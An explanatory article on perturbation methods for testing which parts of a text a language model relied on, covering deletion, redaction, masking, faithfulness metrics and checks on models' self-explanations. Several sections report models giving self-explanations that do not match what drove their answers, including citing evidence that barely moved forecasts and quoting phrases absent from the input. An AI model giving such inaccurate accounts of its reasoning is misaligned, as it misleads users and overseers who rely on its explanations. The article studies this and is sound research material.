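# Altering text to test what a language model relied on: deletion, redaction, null substitution, negation and the off-manifold problem

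## How changing a text tests what a model relied on

Input perturbation is a method for finding which parts of a text influenced the output of a language model, a program trained to predict text one small piece (a token) at a time. An investigator runs the model on a text, alters one part, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. If the answer changes, or the model becomes much less confident in it, the altered part may well have influenced the answer. The method needs no access to the model's internals. This is much of its appeal, because nobody can tell from millions or billions of numerical weights why a given sentence led to a given answer. Investigators use it to find which retrieved document a response depended on, to detect instructions an attacker has hidden in a prompt, and to check whether a classifier relies on something irrelevant.

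A short clinical note will serve as the example:

> A 54-year-old woman has coughed for five days. Her temperature is 39.4 °C. The fever began on Monday.

We ask the model whether she should have a chest X-ray today, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. The target span, meaning the words whose influence we are testing, is the sentence about her temperature. All probabilities for this note, here and later, are invented for illustration.

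### The comparison text is part of the question

Suppose the investigator deletes the temperature sentence and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.80 to 0.62. The drop of 0.18 measures the effect of deleting the sentence, not how much the model relied on it in general, because changing the sentence in other ways gives other figures.

| What stands in place of "Her temperature is 39.4 °C." | Probability of "yes" | Fall from 0.80 |
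|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Her temperature is 37.0 °C. | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Her temperature is 40.2 °C. | 0.83 | −0.03 |

The sentence counted heavily towards an X-ray when compared with a normal reading, but slightly against one when compared with a still higher fever. None of the three figures is the sentence's true influence, because influence can only be measured relative to some other text. The rule that chooses that other text is the replacement function. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that any input feature is important only relative to a counterfactual input, the text the model would have received instead. They add that researchers often present importance scores without mentioning which counterfactual they used.

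Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that agree in every circumstance except one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. They show that 26 methods of explaining models all simulate the removal of some part of the input, and that three choices specify each method: how to remove the part, which behaviour of the model to measure (such as the probability of an answer or the size of its error), and how to combine the measurements into a score for each part. Some methods remove one part at a time; others calculate a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts.

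Mill's condition is hard to meet with text. Deleting the temperature sentence removes the reading, but it also shortens the note and leaves "the fever" referring to something not yet mentioned.

### Score drop, flip and leave-one-out testing

Write x for the original text, x′ for the altered text and ŷ for the answer that the model chose on x. The score drop is then

score drop = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x′)

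where p(ŷ | x) is the probability that the model gives to ŷ after reading x. A flip is a change in the chosen answer itself. With only "yes" and "no" available, the answer flips when the probability of "yes" falls below 0.50, so the normal reading flips it and deletion does not.

A flip is easy to understand and often what a user cares about, but it depends on how close the model already was to changing its answer. The note starts at 0.80, so it can lose 0.29 without a flip. If it had started at 0.55, a drop of 0.06 would have flipped it. Counting only flips therefore misses much influence and can make a trivial influence look decisive.

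Many studies use the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself. The probability of a long response is very small because it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a manageable sum. The choice affects the result. Falls from 0.80 to 0.62 and from 0.20 to 0.02 are both drops of 0.18 in probability, but in natural logarithms the drops are 0.25 and 2.30.

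Leave-one-out testing repeats the experiment for each part of the text in turn. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the formula for a model that answers a question Q from a context C made up of several sources:

leave-one-out score of source s = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

Here R is the response the model gave with the full context. Scoring n sources takes n + 1 runs of the model, one with the full context and one for each removed source. With very many sources, this can take orders of magnitude more compute than producing the response did. *AttriBoT* is a set of methods for approximating the scores with less compute.

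For the clinical note, leave-one-out testing by deletion takes four runs, one on the full note and one with each sentence removed. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.80 for the full note, and falls by 0.06 without the cough sentence, 0.18 without the temperature sentence and 0.02 without the sentence about Monday. The sentence about Monday looks almost irrelevant. But suppose that deleting it together with the temperature sentence lowers the probability to 0.45. That is a drop of 0.35, well above the 0.20 sum of the two separate drops. Either sentence alone indicates that the woman has a fever, so each partly compensates when the other is deleted. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the premise that fails here the "linearity assumption", which holds that different parts of the input contribute independently. They find it behind much of the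 literature and decline to endorse it.

### Early work on erasure

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) gave an early general treatment of erasure for neural networks that process language, in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased whole words, units inside the network, and single dimensions of the numerical vectors that represent words, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On sentences from film reviews, erasing "masterpiece" harmed their best sentiment classifier more than erasing any other word.

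Some words had negative importance, meaning that the classifier did better without them. One example was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label, where the word pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. Li and colleagues used such cases to diagnose errors, which made sense because they were scoring the correct label. Later work mostly scores the answer the model gave, which is better for explaining that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

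They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the model's decision. Trying every combination is infeasible for all but very short texts, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose the words. It earned a reward for flipping the label, and the reward was smaller the more words it removed. On hotel reviews, it tended to pick phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service.

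Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it became one of the most widely used methods of this kind. LIME treats a text as a list of words, each present or absent. It generates many random versions with some of the words missing, runs the classifier on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions that stay close to the original. The coefficient of a word estimates how much its presence adds to the probability of the class. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier's 94% accuracy on held-out data did not reveal that its influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples,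 and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

An explanation such as "the model recommended an X-ray because of the fever" can be convincing even if the fever had no effect on the recommendation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from how convincing people find the explanation, and they warn that a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend alongside a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it. They also argue that human ratings should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Since any explanation simplifies, they want researchers to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

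Perturbation offers a test that does without human ratings. If an explanation cites certain words as the evidence, one can remove those words, or keep only those words, and see what happens to the answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned both ideas into standard metrics for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. With r for the cited words:

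comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the cited evidence makes the model less confident in its answer. For sufficiency, a low score is good because it means that the cited evidence alone is almost enough to support the answer. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the cited evidence, which would be strange if it had relied on that evidence.

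Suppose an explanation for the clinical note cites the two sentences about fever. Removing both leaves only the cough sentence and lowers the probability to 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. Keeping only the fever sentences gives a probability of 0.74, so sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06. The explanation does well on both measures, because a high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency are better. An explanation that cited only the cough sentence would do badly on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.35.

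The benchmark results show why one should measure faithfulness separately from agreement with human judgments. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers in a network that govern how much each token contributes to the next stage of processing. The attention weights agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest had more effect, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129. Removing words in random order still scored 0.058, since almost any cut changes the model's output somewhat. This is why experiments need control edits, which are comparable changes that leave the tested evidence alone.

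Both formulas use deletion, but they could use other replacements. Hase and colleagues write them with the replacement function as an explicit term. A comprehensiveness score means little unless the reader knows what, if anything, replaced the evidence.

The two metrics can also give different results, usually because the context repeats information. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) measured how much of the accuracy gained from a full context remains when a model sees only the top-ranked passage, and how much is lost when only that passage is removed. With one attribution method on the model Llama 3 8B, the top passage alone recovered 46% of the gain, but removing it lost only 6%. Such a passage is sufficient but not necessary, because the rest of the context can supply the same information.

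The duplicate may also be in the model itself. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation passage that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage changes nothing, and the passage scores near zero, as an irrelevant one would. They compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after fine-tuning that put the relevant knowledge into the model's weights. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it when the model already knows the fact. That seems right if the purpose is to find documents a person can use to verify the answer. If the purpose is to learn whether this model needed this passage,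 a score near zero is correct, but it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant to the answer.

### Five ways to alter the target span

The alterations in common use differ in what they put where the target span stood:

- Deletion removes the span and closes the gap, so that "The fever began on Monday" follows directly after the cough.
- Redaction hides the span behind a visible marker, such as [REDACTED] or the mask token that some models met in training.
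- Null substitution puts in text meant to carry no evidence either way, for instance "Her temperature was taken."
- Negation puts in a statement that the span is false: "Her temperature is not 39.4 °C."
- Infilling puts in wording that a language model finds likely in that place, perhaps "She also has a sore throat."

Each makes a different comparison, so each may give a different score drop for the same sentence and model. They also differ in how natural the altered text looks. A text is off-manifold when it lies outside the range of texts that occur naturally, for instance because its grammar or coherence is broken. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which random deletion can reduce to "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond to that fragment in ways that have little to do with the missing words.

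## Deletion of evidence

An investigator can delete a single token or word, a sentence, or a whole document, such as a passage that a search system added to the prompt. Deleting a smaller unit is more likely to break the surrounding text.

Deleting "39.4" from the second sentence of the clinical note leaves "Her temperature is °C." This removes the reading but also makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the model may react to either change. Deleting a single "not" can reverse what a sentence means. Deleting the whole temperature sentence keeps the grammar intact, and the only remaining problem is that "the fever" refers to a temperature the note no longer gives. A deletion of any size shortens the text and moves all later words to earlier positions. A model can be sensitive to both changes. For example, length could affect its output if short notes in its training data mostly described minor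 complaints.

Deleting a whole sentence or document usually leaves more natural text than deleting part of one, because ordinary texts also differ in what they include. Many real notes, for example, give no temperature. Retrieved passages mostly come from separate sources and do not refer to one another, so a prompt with four of them looks as natural as a prompt with five. Deletion can still shorten the text considerably. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) examines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages found by a search. Deleting unhelpful paragraphs shortened the prompt by about 451 tokens on average.

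In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) provide some evidence that the effect of deleting a passage mainly reflects the loss of its content. They gave the model Qwen-3 8B five retrieved passages for each of 200 questions that require facts from more than one article. They then altered one passage, where possible a supporting one that the model reported using. Deleting it cut accuracy from 58.5% to 28.5%. Replacing it with an unhelpful passage on a related topic cut accuracy to 27.0%, so having one fewer passage cannot explain much of the fall. Adding a second copy of the original passage, which lengthens the prompt but removes no evidence, left accuracy at 58.5%.

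### Input reduction

Deleting words can also mislead because a model may stay confident about text that no longer means anything. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure they called input reduction. They repeatedly deleted the word whose removal least reduced the model's confidence in its prediction, rescoring the remaining words each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. To save computation, they estimated these reductions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. They report that the estimates selected the same words as actually deleting each one. They also followed several candidate deletions at each step to find the shortest text that preserved the prediction.

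They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another (SNLI). They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. Crowd workers then attempted 200 examples per task that the model had got right. Some workers saw the originals and others saw the reduced versions.

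| Task | Average number of words left | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, pairs with implication | 1.50 (all SNLI pairs) | 76.4 | 27.7 |

The reduced versions were constructed so that the models gave the same answers as they did to the originals, and the models' confidence was similar. For the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did".

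Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and its paragraph named the practice grounds of both teams. The first word deleted was "Broncos". Without it, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the model still chose the right answer with about the same confidence, even when only "Where did practice Super?" was left.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training rewards a model for confident answers to complete questions and never teaches it to be unsure about fragments. As evidence, they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts, and the average reduced SQuAD question grew to 4.97 words with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. They consider the low score for "Broncos" correct, since the model did neglect the word. But testing one deletion at a time cannot expose a fault that appears only after several deletions.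 In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one supposedly unimportant word was deleted.

Overconfidence may not fully explain these results. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI sentences to a second model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, far above the one third expected by chance. This suggests that both models had learned the same statistical cues from their shared training data and that the leftover words contained those cues. If so, the models did rely on those words, even though the fragments look absurd to people. Little can be inferred from the word counts about current language models, because these were small networks built for single tasks. The experiment does show that a model's high confidence when given a fragment is poor evidence that the fragment contains the reasons for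 its original answer.

### Redundant evidence and joint deletion

In the clinical note, the two sentences about fever are partly redundant, and only deleting both flips the answer to "no". Someone who deleted one sentence at a time would find no flip and might conclude that the fever did not matter. A null result from a single deletion shows only that the model could reach the same answer without that span while everything else was present; the model may still have used the span when it was there.

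In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish three questions: whether the answer needs a particular region of the document, whether it depends on the fact stated in that region, and which statement of the fact the model read. Removing one region answers only the first question, and removing every statement of the fact answers the second. If two regions state the same fact, no combination of removals can show which one the model used.

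They measured how much this matters in long documents with charts and tables, hiding regions instead of deleting them. Every question was about a fact that appeared more than once in the input. Across four models, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the region marked as evidence was hidden, but became wrong when every known copy of the fact was hidden. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions. In a broader sample, about one question in five had a copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence, often in a sentence that repeated a number from a chart.

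Jain and Vedam tested joint deletion on 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. F1 fell by 0.205 without the first passage, 0.186 without the second and 0.493 without both. These averages exaggerate the interaction, because some questions depend on the first passage and others on the second. On average, deleting both passages lowered F1 by only 0.046 more than whichever single deletion was more harmful for that question. But in 13.7% of the questions, F1 fell only when both passages were deleted.

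Joint deletion is difficult because there are so many combinations to test. With n spans there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 sets of one or more spans, and each set requires another run of the model. Three sentences give only seven sets, but twenty passages give 190 pairs and 1,048,575 sets. Larger deletions also disturb the text more, so they need control edits that delete the same amount of unrelated text.

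One way to reduce the number of model runs is to delete random sets of spans and fit a linear model to the results. LIME does this with words, and ContextCite does it with longer passages. But redundant evidence breaks the linearity assumption. When Yuan and colleagues applied ContextCite to text with repeated facts, the marked passage received about a third of the score it would have received as the only source, because the method divided the score among the copies.

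The alternative is to choose which passages to hide by their content. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in question, search the document for candidate passages and check whether each one stated the same fact. Hiding everything it found closed 78% of the gap between hiding one region and hiding all the known copies. Hiding every passage with a matching number or phrase was at least as effective at removing the answer, but it covered three times the area, since a figure such as "41%" can recur with an unrelated meaning.

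Deleting every copy of the evidence from the prompt still leaves any copy in the model's memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026), a paper on where the claims in retrieval-based answers come from, illustrates the difficulty. It reports AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six models, score drops from deleting one passage reached an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667. Deleting the whole context raised this to between 0.619 and 0.751.

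Trinh and colleagues nevertheless use small drops to infer that the model already knew something. Their rule sets negative drops to zero and divides each remaining drop by the total. If a passage's share is below 1/k, where k is the number of passages, they attribute its content mainly to knowledge in the model's weights. Measured in log-probability, the shares for the three sentences of the clinical note are about 22%, 71% and 7%, and the threshold is 33%. The rule would therefore classify the start of this woman's fever as something the model learned in training, but the model could not have learned it there. The sentence about Monday has a small share partly because the temperature sentence also reveals the fever.

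### Deleting the evidence that a model cites

When a model explains its answer, an investigator can delete the passages it cites. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, did this with forecasts of whether a clinical trial would finish or stop early. Two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, were given the same 250 trial protocols. For each protocol, they gave the probability of early termination as a whole number from 0 to 100 and quoted up to five phrases as evidence. Shen deleted the lines or sentences containing those phrases and submitted the shortened protocol again. As a control, Shen also deleted random passages, equal in number and similar in total length.

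For 37% of the protocols, deepseek-v4-flash returned exactly the same probability after losing its cited evidence. For GPT-5.6-terra the figure was 14%.

The most worrying interpretation is that the explanations were unfaithful because the models cited passages that had little effect on their forecasts. The control, which deleted random passages, gives this some support. Deleting the cited passages moved the forecasts of deepseek-v4-flash by 0.152 on average, compared with 0.110 for random passages. For GPT-5.6-terra, the figures were 0.109 and 0.091. If the forecasts had relied mainly on the cited passages, the gaps would probably have been wider.

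Redundancy could produce the same result. For example, a protocol that requires confirmed rectal cancer probably also mentions rectal cancer in its title. Some cited evidence may also have stayed in the text, because Shen could not locate about 17% of the phrases that deepseek-v4-flash claimed to quote. The model used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of 5%, so rounding could hide a small change in its assessment. Shen gives this as the reason so many forecasts were identical before and after an edit. The model may also have relied on a general expectation about such trials. It could have remembered the outcome from training, but its balanced accuracy was only 61%, where guessing gives 50%, so it can't have done this often.

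Results from a second task suggest that the share of unchanged answers depends heavily on what the model has to predict. When the two models estimated the number of participants in a trial, their order reversed: deepseek-v4-flash left fewer estimates unchanged (9%) than GPT-5.6-terra (25%). For both models, deleting the cited passages now had about 1.8 times the effect of deleting random ones. The 37% is therefore not an estimate of how many explanations were unfaithful. Some forecasts may have stayed the same because the model rounded its answer or because the cited facts were repeated elsewhere in the text, and some of those that changed might have changed after any deletion. Deleting every restatement of the cited facts would test the effect of repetition, and a finer measure of the model's confidence would test the effect of rounding.

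### Crossing deletion with addition

Deletion can also improve an answer. Du tested this on questions that the model Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly, taken from two benchmarks whose questions require facts from several articles. Of 1,200 selected failures, 1,190 recurred when Du reran the model. Du then applied two repairs, separately and together. One added supporting paragraphs that the search had missed. The other deleted paragraphs that, according to a series of checks, supported neither the correct answer nor any fact needed to reach it.

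Let Y(a, d) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, where a = 1 means that Du added the missing support and d = 1 means that Du deleted the unhelpful paragraphs. The quantities to estimate are

effect of addition = average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

effect of deletion = average of Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The model initially fails every question, so Y(0, 0) is always 0 and each effect is the share of failures that the edit repairs. Addition applies only to the 600 failures in which support was missing, and it repaired 197 of them, or 32.8% (95% confidence interval 29.2% to 36.7%). Deletion repaired 162 of all 1,190 failures, or 13.6% (11.7% to 15.5%). It worked more often when the prompt already contained all the support (18.5%) than when some was missing (8.8%). For example, the model named the wrong film when asked whether *Docteur Françoise Gailland* or *Golden Legs* came out first, but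 answered correctly after Du deleted the unhelpful paragraphs.

Shorter prompts might explain some of these repairs, so in a separate sample Du used unrelated text to match the prompts in length and position. Addition still had an effect of 22.3 percentage points and deletion 10.1, so the content of the paragraphs mattered as well as their length. If deleting a paragraph flips the answer, the paragraph influenced the answer but may have been a distraction rather than evidence.

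The crossed design also finds cases that single edits miss. In 7.5% of the 1,190 failures, only the two edits together produced a correct answer, while 64.6% stayed wrong whichever edits Du made. The average of Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) summarises the interaction, and it was 0.058 for the failures with missing support. This average can hide interactions that cancel, because a question that needs both edits contributes +1 and a question that either edit alone repairs contributes −1.

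Du repeated the experiment on 600 of the questions with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Deletion repaired 2.4% to 12.8% of failures, depending on the model. Where support was missing, any two models had the same pattern of successes and failures across the edits on only 54% to 69% of the questions both had originally got wrong. Du also trained classifiers to predict Qwen3-4B's pattern from the original question, context and wrong answer. The best classifier was right 63.7% of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the most common pattern (64.6%).

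## Redaction and masking

Redaction hides the target span but marks where it was, so the second sentence of the clinical note becomes "Her temperature is [REDACTED]." Researchers also call this masking, especially when something other than ordinary text fills the gap. The four common forms differ in what the model receives instead of "39.4 °C".

| Form | What the model receives | What the investigator needs |
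|---|---|---|
| Visible marker | Ordinary text such as [REDACTED] | The ability to write a prompt |
| Trained mask token | A special token that stood for hidden words during training | A model trained with such a token |
| Zeroed embedding | Zeros instead of the numbers that represent the word | Access to the model's internals |
| Blocked attention | The original words, at positions that the rest of the network cannot read | Access to the model's internals |

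A visible marker works with any model, including one available only through an online service. Mask tokens exist mainly in models like BERT, which learned language by filling in hidden words. The token appears many times in such a model's original training, but it may not appear at all when the model is later trained as a classifier. Most chat models have no mask token because they learned by predicting the next token.

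An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. Setting them all to zero removes the token, but the model has not learned to treat zeros as a missing token. No real token has that embedding, so the network's response is hard to predict.

Blocking attention leaves the words in the input but cuts the connections from them to other tokens. The investigator sets the attention weights on the hidden positions to zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. The block has to cover every layer and every later token. If it covers only the position where the model produces its answer, the model may still get information about the reading through its representation of the word "fever". A complete block works much like deletion, except that later words keep their original positions.

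### What a visible marker keeps and adds

Replacing text with a marker such as [REDACTED] avoids some of the damage that deletion does. "Her temperature is [REDACTED]" is still a complete sentence, and "the fever" in the next sentence can still refer to the temperature. Later words stay roughly where they were, though they may shift slightly because a model may split [REDACTED] into several tokens. Replacing a whole paragraph with a single marker shortens the text almost as much as deletion does. One marker per word keeps the length closer to the original but makes the text stranger.

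The marker also adds information. The redacted sentence still implies that someone measured the woman's temperature, and it shows that someone hid the result. Either fact could affect the answer. Staff may be more likely to record a temperature when a patient looks ill, and in ordinary documents people mostly redact sensitive details such as names and secrets. Redacting the reading therefore tests what the model answers when the note implies that a reading exists but hides its value, while deleting the sentence tests what it answers when the note mentions no reading.

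Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62 on the redacted note, a drop of 0.18. Deleting the whole sentence produced the same drop, but possibly for different reasons. With redaction, the hint that someone measured her temperature might raise the probability of an X-ray while the odd marker makes the model less confident, and the two effects could partly cancel. A model may also favour one particular answer whenever much of its input is masked, which is called missingness bias.

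### Guessing the hidden text and answering "unknown"

A model can sometimes infer what a marker hides. In a patient's note, the words "Her temperature is" before the marker show what kind of information is missing, and "The fever began on Monday" shows that the reading was above normal. So redaction measures only what the exact reading added to the rest of the note. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the reading, or it may have guessed it closely enough to give the same answer.

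The result also depends on which answers the prompt allows. Suppose we add "cannot tell" as a third answer, and the redacted note now gives "yes" 0.31, "no" 0.19 and "cannot tell" 0.50. The chosen answer has flipped from "yes" to "cannot tell", but "yes" still has 62% of the probability shared by the two definite answers, so there would have been no flip without the third option. A flip to "cannot tell" shows that the model no longer gives a definite answer, not that the opposite answer has become more likely than the original one.

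Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, let models answer "unknown" and treated that answer as the sign that essential words had been removed. They did this because earlier researchers had found that ChatGPT tended not to label a text positive or negative when information was missing, and that its stated confidence scores were unreliable.

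One of their examples asks whether a news paragraph implies that Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB. Llama 2 70B first answered "yes". When asked to redact the important words, it hid "Hotmail", "250MB" and the names of three rivals, and it then answered "unknown" from the redacted paragraph. That paragraph still mentioned Microsoft's e-mail service, so a knowledgeable reader could have guessed "Hotmail", but not the storage figure.

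When the marker was [REMOVED], the model gave the same answer and in some runs added that the paragraph had "several blank spaces" where important information might have been. This suggests that it reacted to the visible gaps as well as to the missing facts. But the remark is the model's own explanation of its answer, and the experiment was meant to test whether such explanations are reliable. The prompt also included a warning that words might be missing and the option to answer "unknown". Both could make the model more cautious than it would be with an ordinary incomplete paragraph.

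### Redaction as a check on self-explanations

An explanation that a model gives for its own answer is a self-explanation. Madsen and colleagues tested three kinds. A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the text that should produce a different answer. In a feature attribution explanation, the model lists the words that it needed. In a redaction explanation, it returns the text with those words hidden. For a redaction explanation of a film review, the check runs as follows:

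1. The model classifies the original review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. The prompt mentions that the review may contain redacted words.
2. The model receives the review again and must replace the most important words with [REDACTED], so that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
3. In a new session, the model classifies its redacted review with exactly the same prompt as in step 1.
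4. The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review.

Step 3 needs a new session because the model might otherwise answer "unknown" to fit the instruction in step 2. The check for feature attribution is almost the same, but a program hides the listed words. For a counterfactual explanation, the model must give the answer the edit was supposed to produce. Madsen and colleagues discarded cases that the model had first classified wrongly. If a model mistakes a positive review for a negative one and then has to make it negative, it could pass without changing anything.

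The experiments used four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), answering simple questions about artificial stories (bAbI-1), answering multiple-choice questions about more natural stories (MCTest), and deciding whether a passage implies a statement (RTE). The models were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion), and Mistral (7 billion).

| Kind of self-explanation | Better results | Worse results |
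|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Llama 2 and Mistral on film reviews | Falcon on all tasks |
| Feature attribution | Llama 2 70B on bAbI-1 and RTE; Mistral 7B on film reviews | Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B |
| Redaction | Falcon 40B on film reviews and MCTest | Falcon 40B on bAbI-1, where it did worse than Falcon 7B |

No model was consistently reliable. Even on film reviews alone, the most faithful kind of explanation was the counterfactual for Llama 2, feature attribution for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not generally trust self-explanations. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

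Madsen and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama 2 70B with [REMOVED] instead of [REDACTED] to see whether the choice of marker mattered. The faithfulness of the model's redaction explanations hardly changed, and its accuracy on the original texts was about the same whether the prompt mentioned redacted words, removed words or neither. The exact label therefore made little difference for this one model. The markers could still affect results, because both show that text is missing, and a reaction to the gap itself would appear with either.

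They also argue that markers do not create out-of-distribution inputs. They say a model's own redacted text must be in-distribution because the model wrote it, and they found that hiding the listed words with a program gave similar results. Neither point establishes this. A model can write unusual text when a prompt asks for it. Both versions also contain the same markers, so comparing them cannot reveal a disturbance that the markers cause in both.

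A failed check is hard to interpret too. Madsen and colleagues point out that a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. It may also be that no short explanation would have passed, and Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) provide evidence of this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They limited most explanations to one word and counted an explanation as faithful if acting on it changed the model's prediction. They also ran leave-one-out tests, replacing each word in turn with [REDACTED] to find the one whose replacement lowered the score most.

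On 1,000 tweets, redacting the word that Tulu-2 7B named as most important changed the model's prediction in 12.4% of cases. Redacting the word whose absence most lowered the predicted answer's score changed it in 34.2%. When a model chooses between two answers, no other choice of word should do better, because if redacting any single word flips the answer, redacting the one with the largest score drop does too. So for about two thirds of the tweets, probably no single-word redaction would have changed the prediction. The model's 12.4% is still poor, but it should be compared with 34.2%, not 100%.

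Doi and colleagues then trained two models on explanations built from the words with the largest drops. On new tweets, the share of faithful redaction explanations rose from 10.2% to 27.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 11.0% to 20.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Across both models, three tasks and three kinds of explanation, faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on correct answers to the tasks mostly brought little or no improvement.

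Doi and colleagues used the same marker, [REDACTED], to select the words and to check the redactions. The models may therefore have learned which words matter when [REDACTED] replaces them, and different words might matter under other replacements. The counterfactual results are somewhat reassuring because that check uses no marker. On tweets, the larger model's share of faithful counterfactuals rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. Doi and colleagues also report that training on one kind of explanation improved the others.

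The checks can also disagree about the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of faithfulness on explanations written in full sentences. One adapts the counterfactual check from Madsen and colleagues. The other averages three tests, one of which uses redaction. For that test, the model names five important words, and an investigator hides them all. If the model does not then recognise that it has too little information, the explanation scores zero. Otherwise the investigator hides the words one at a time, and the score is the share of cases in which the model answers "insufficient". An explanation that gives the same evidence twice would therefore probably score low.

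The two measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations, partly because Dhaini and colleagues labelled an explanation faithful on the three-part measure only if its score was in the top quarter. If half of the explanations passed the counterfactual check and the two measures were unrelated, the measures would disagree on 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 50% of cases. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a single measure, but it cannot show that the redaction test is at fault, because the three-part score also includes two other tests. The edits also mainly changed the explanation rather than the original question, so they were a better test of whether the model could answer from the explanation than of what had produced its first answer.

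### Redacting identifiers from tool results

Redaction can also show that a model succeeds for the wrong reason. In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to predict whether an immune-cell receptor will bind to a particular peptide, a short fragment of protein. The prompts contained the relevant sequences and the results of five biological analysis tools. On 4,898 test cases with peptides outside the training group, the model's AUROC was 0.8136. A version without the tool results scored 0.4928, no better than guessing, so the model appeared to have learned to use biological evidence.

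Liu and colleagues first looked for text in the tool results that could give away the answer. They trained simple classifiers on fragments of words and numbers, without using biological knowledge. A classifier given all five results did no better than chance, but one given only the third reached 0.6365. Adding the other results one by one gradually hid the pattern.

A protein database identifier in a filename leaked information about the answer. For example, identifiers that began with 21 were associated with binding, and those that began with 17 with non-binding. A lookup table based on the first two digits alone reached an AUROC of 0.6967. This showed that the identifiers could predict the answer, but not that the language model used them.

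To test that, Liu and colleagues replaced every identifier with a placeholder and reran the same model without further training. They had to search the whole prompt because the fifth tool's result repeated the identifier. In a separate run, they replaced every peptide sequence with a different placeholder.

| Version of the prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.8136 |
| Identifiers redacted | 0.4972 |
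| Peptide sequences redacted | 0.8152 |
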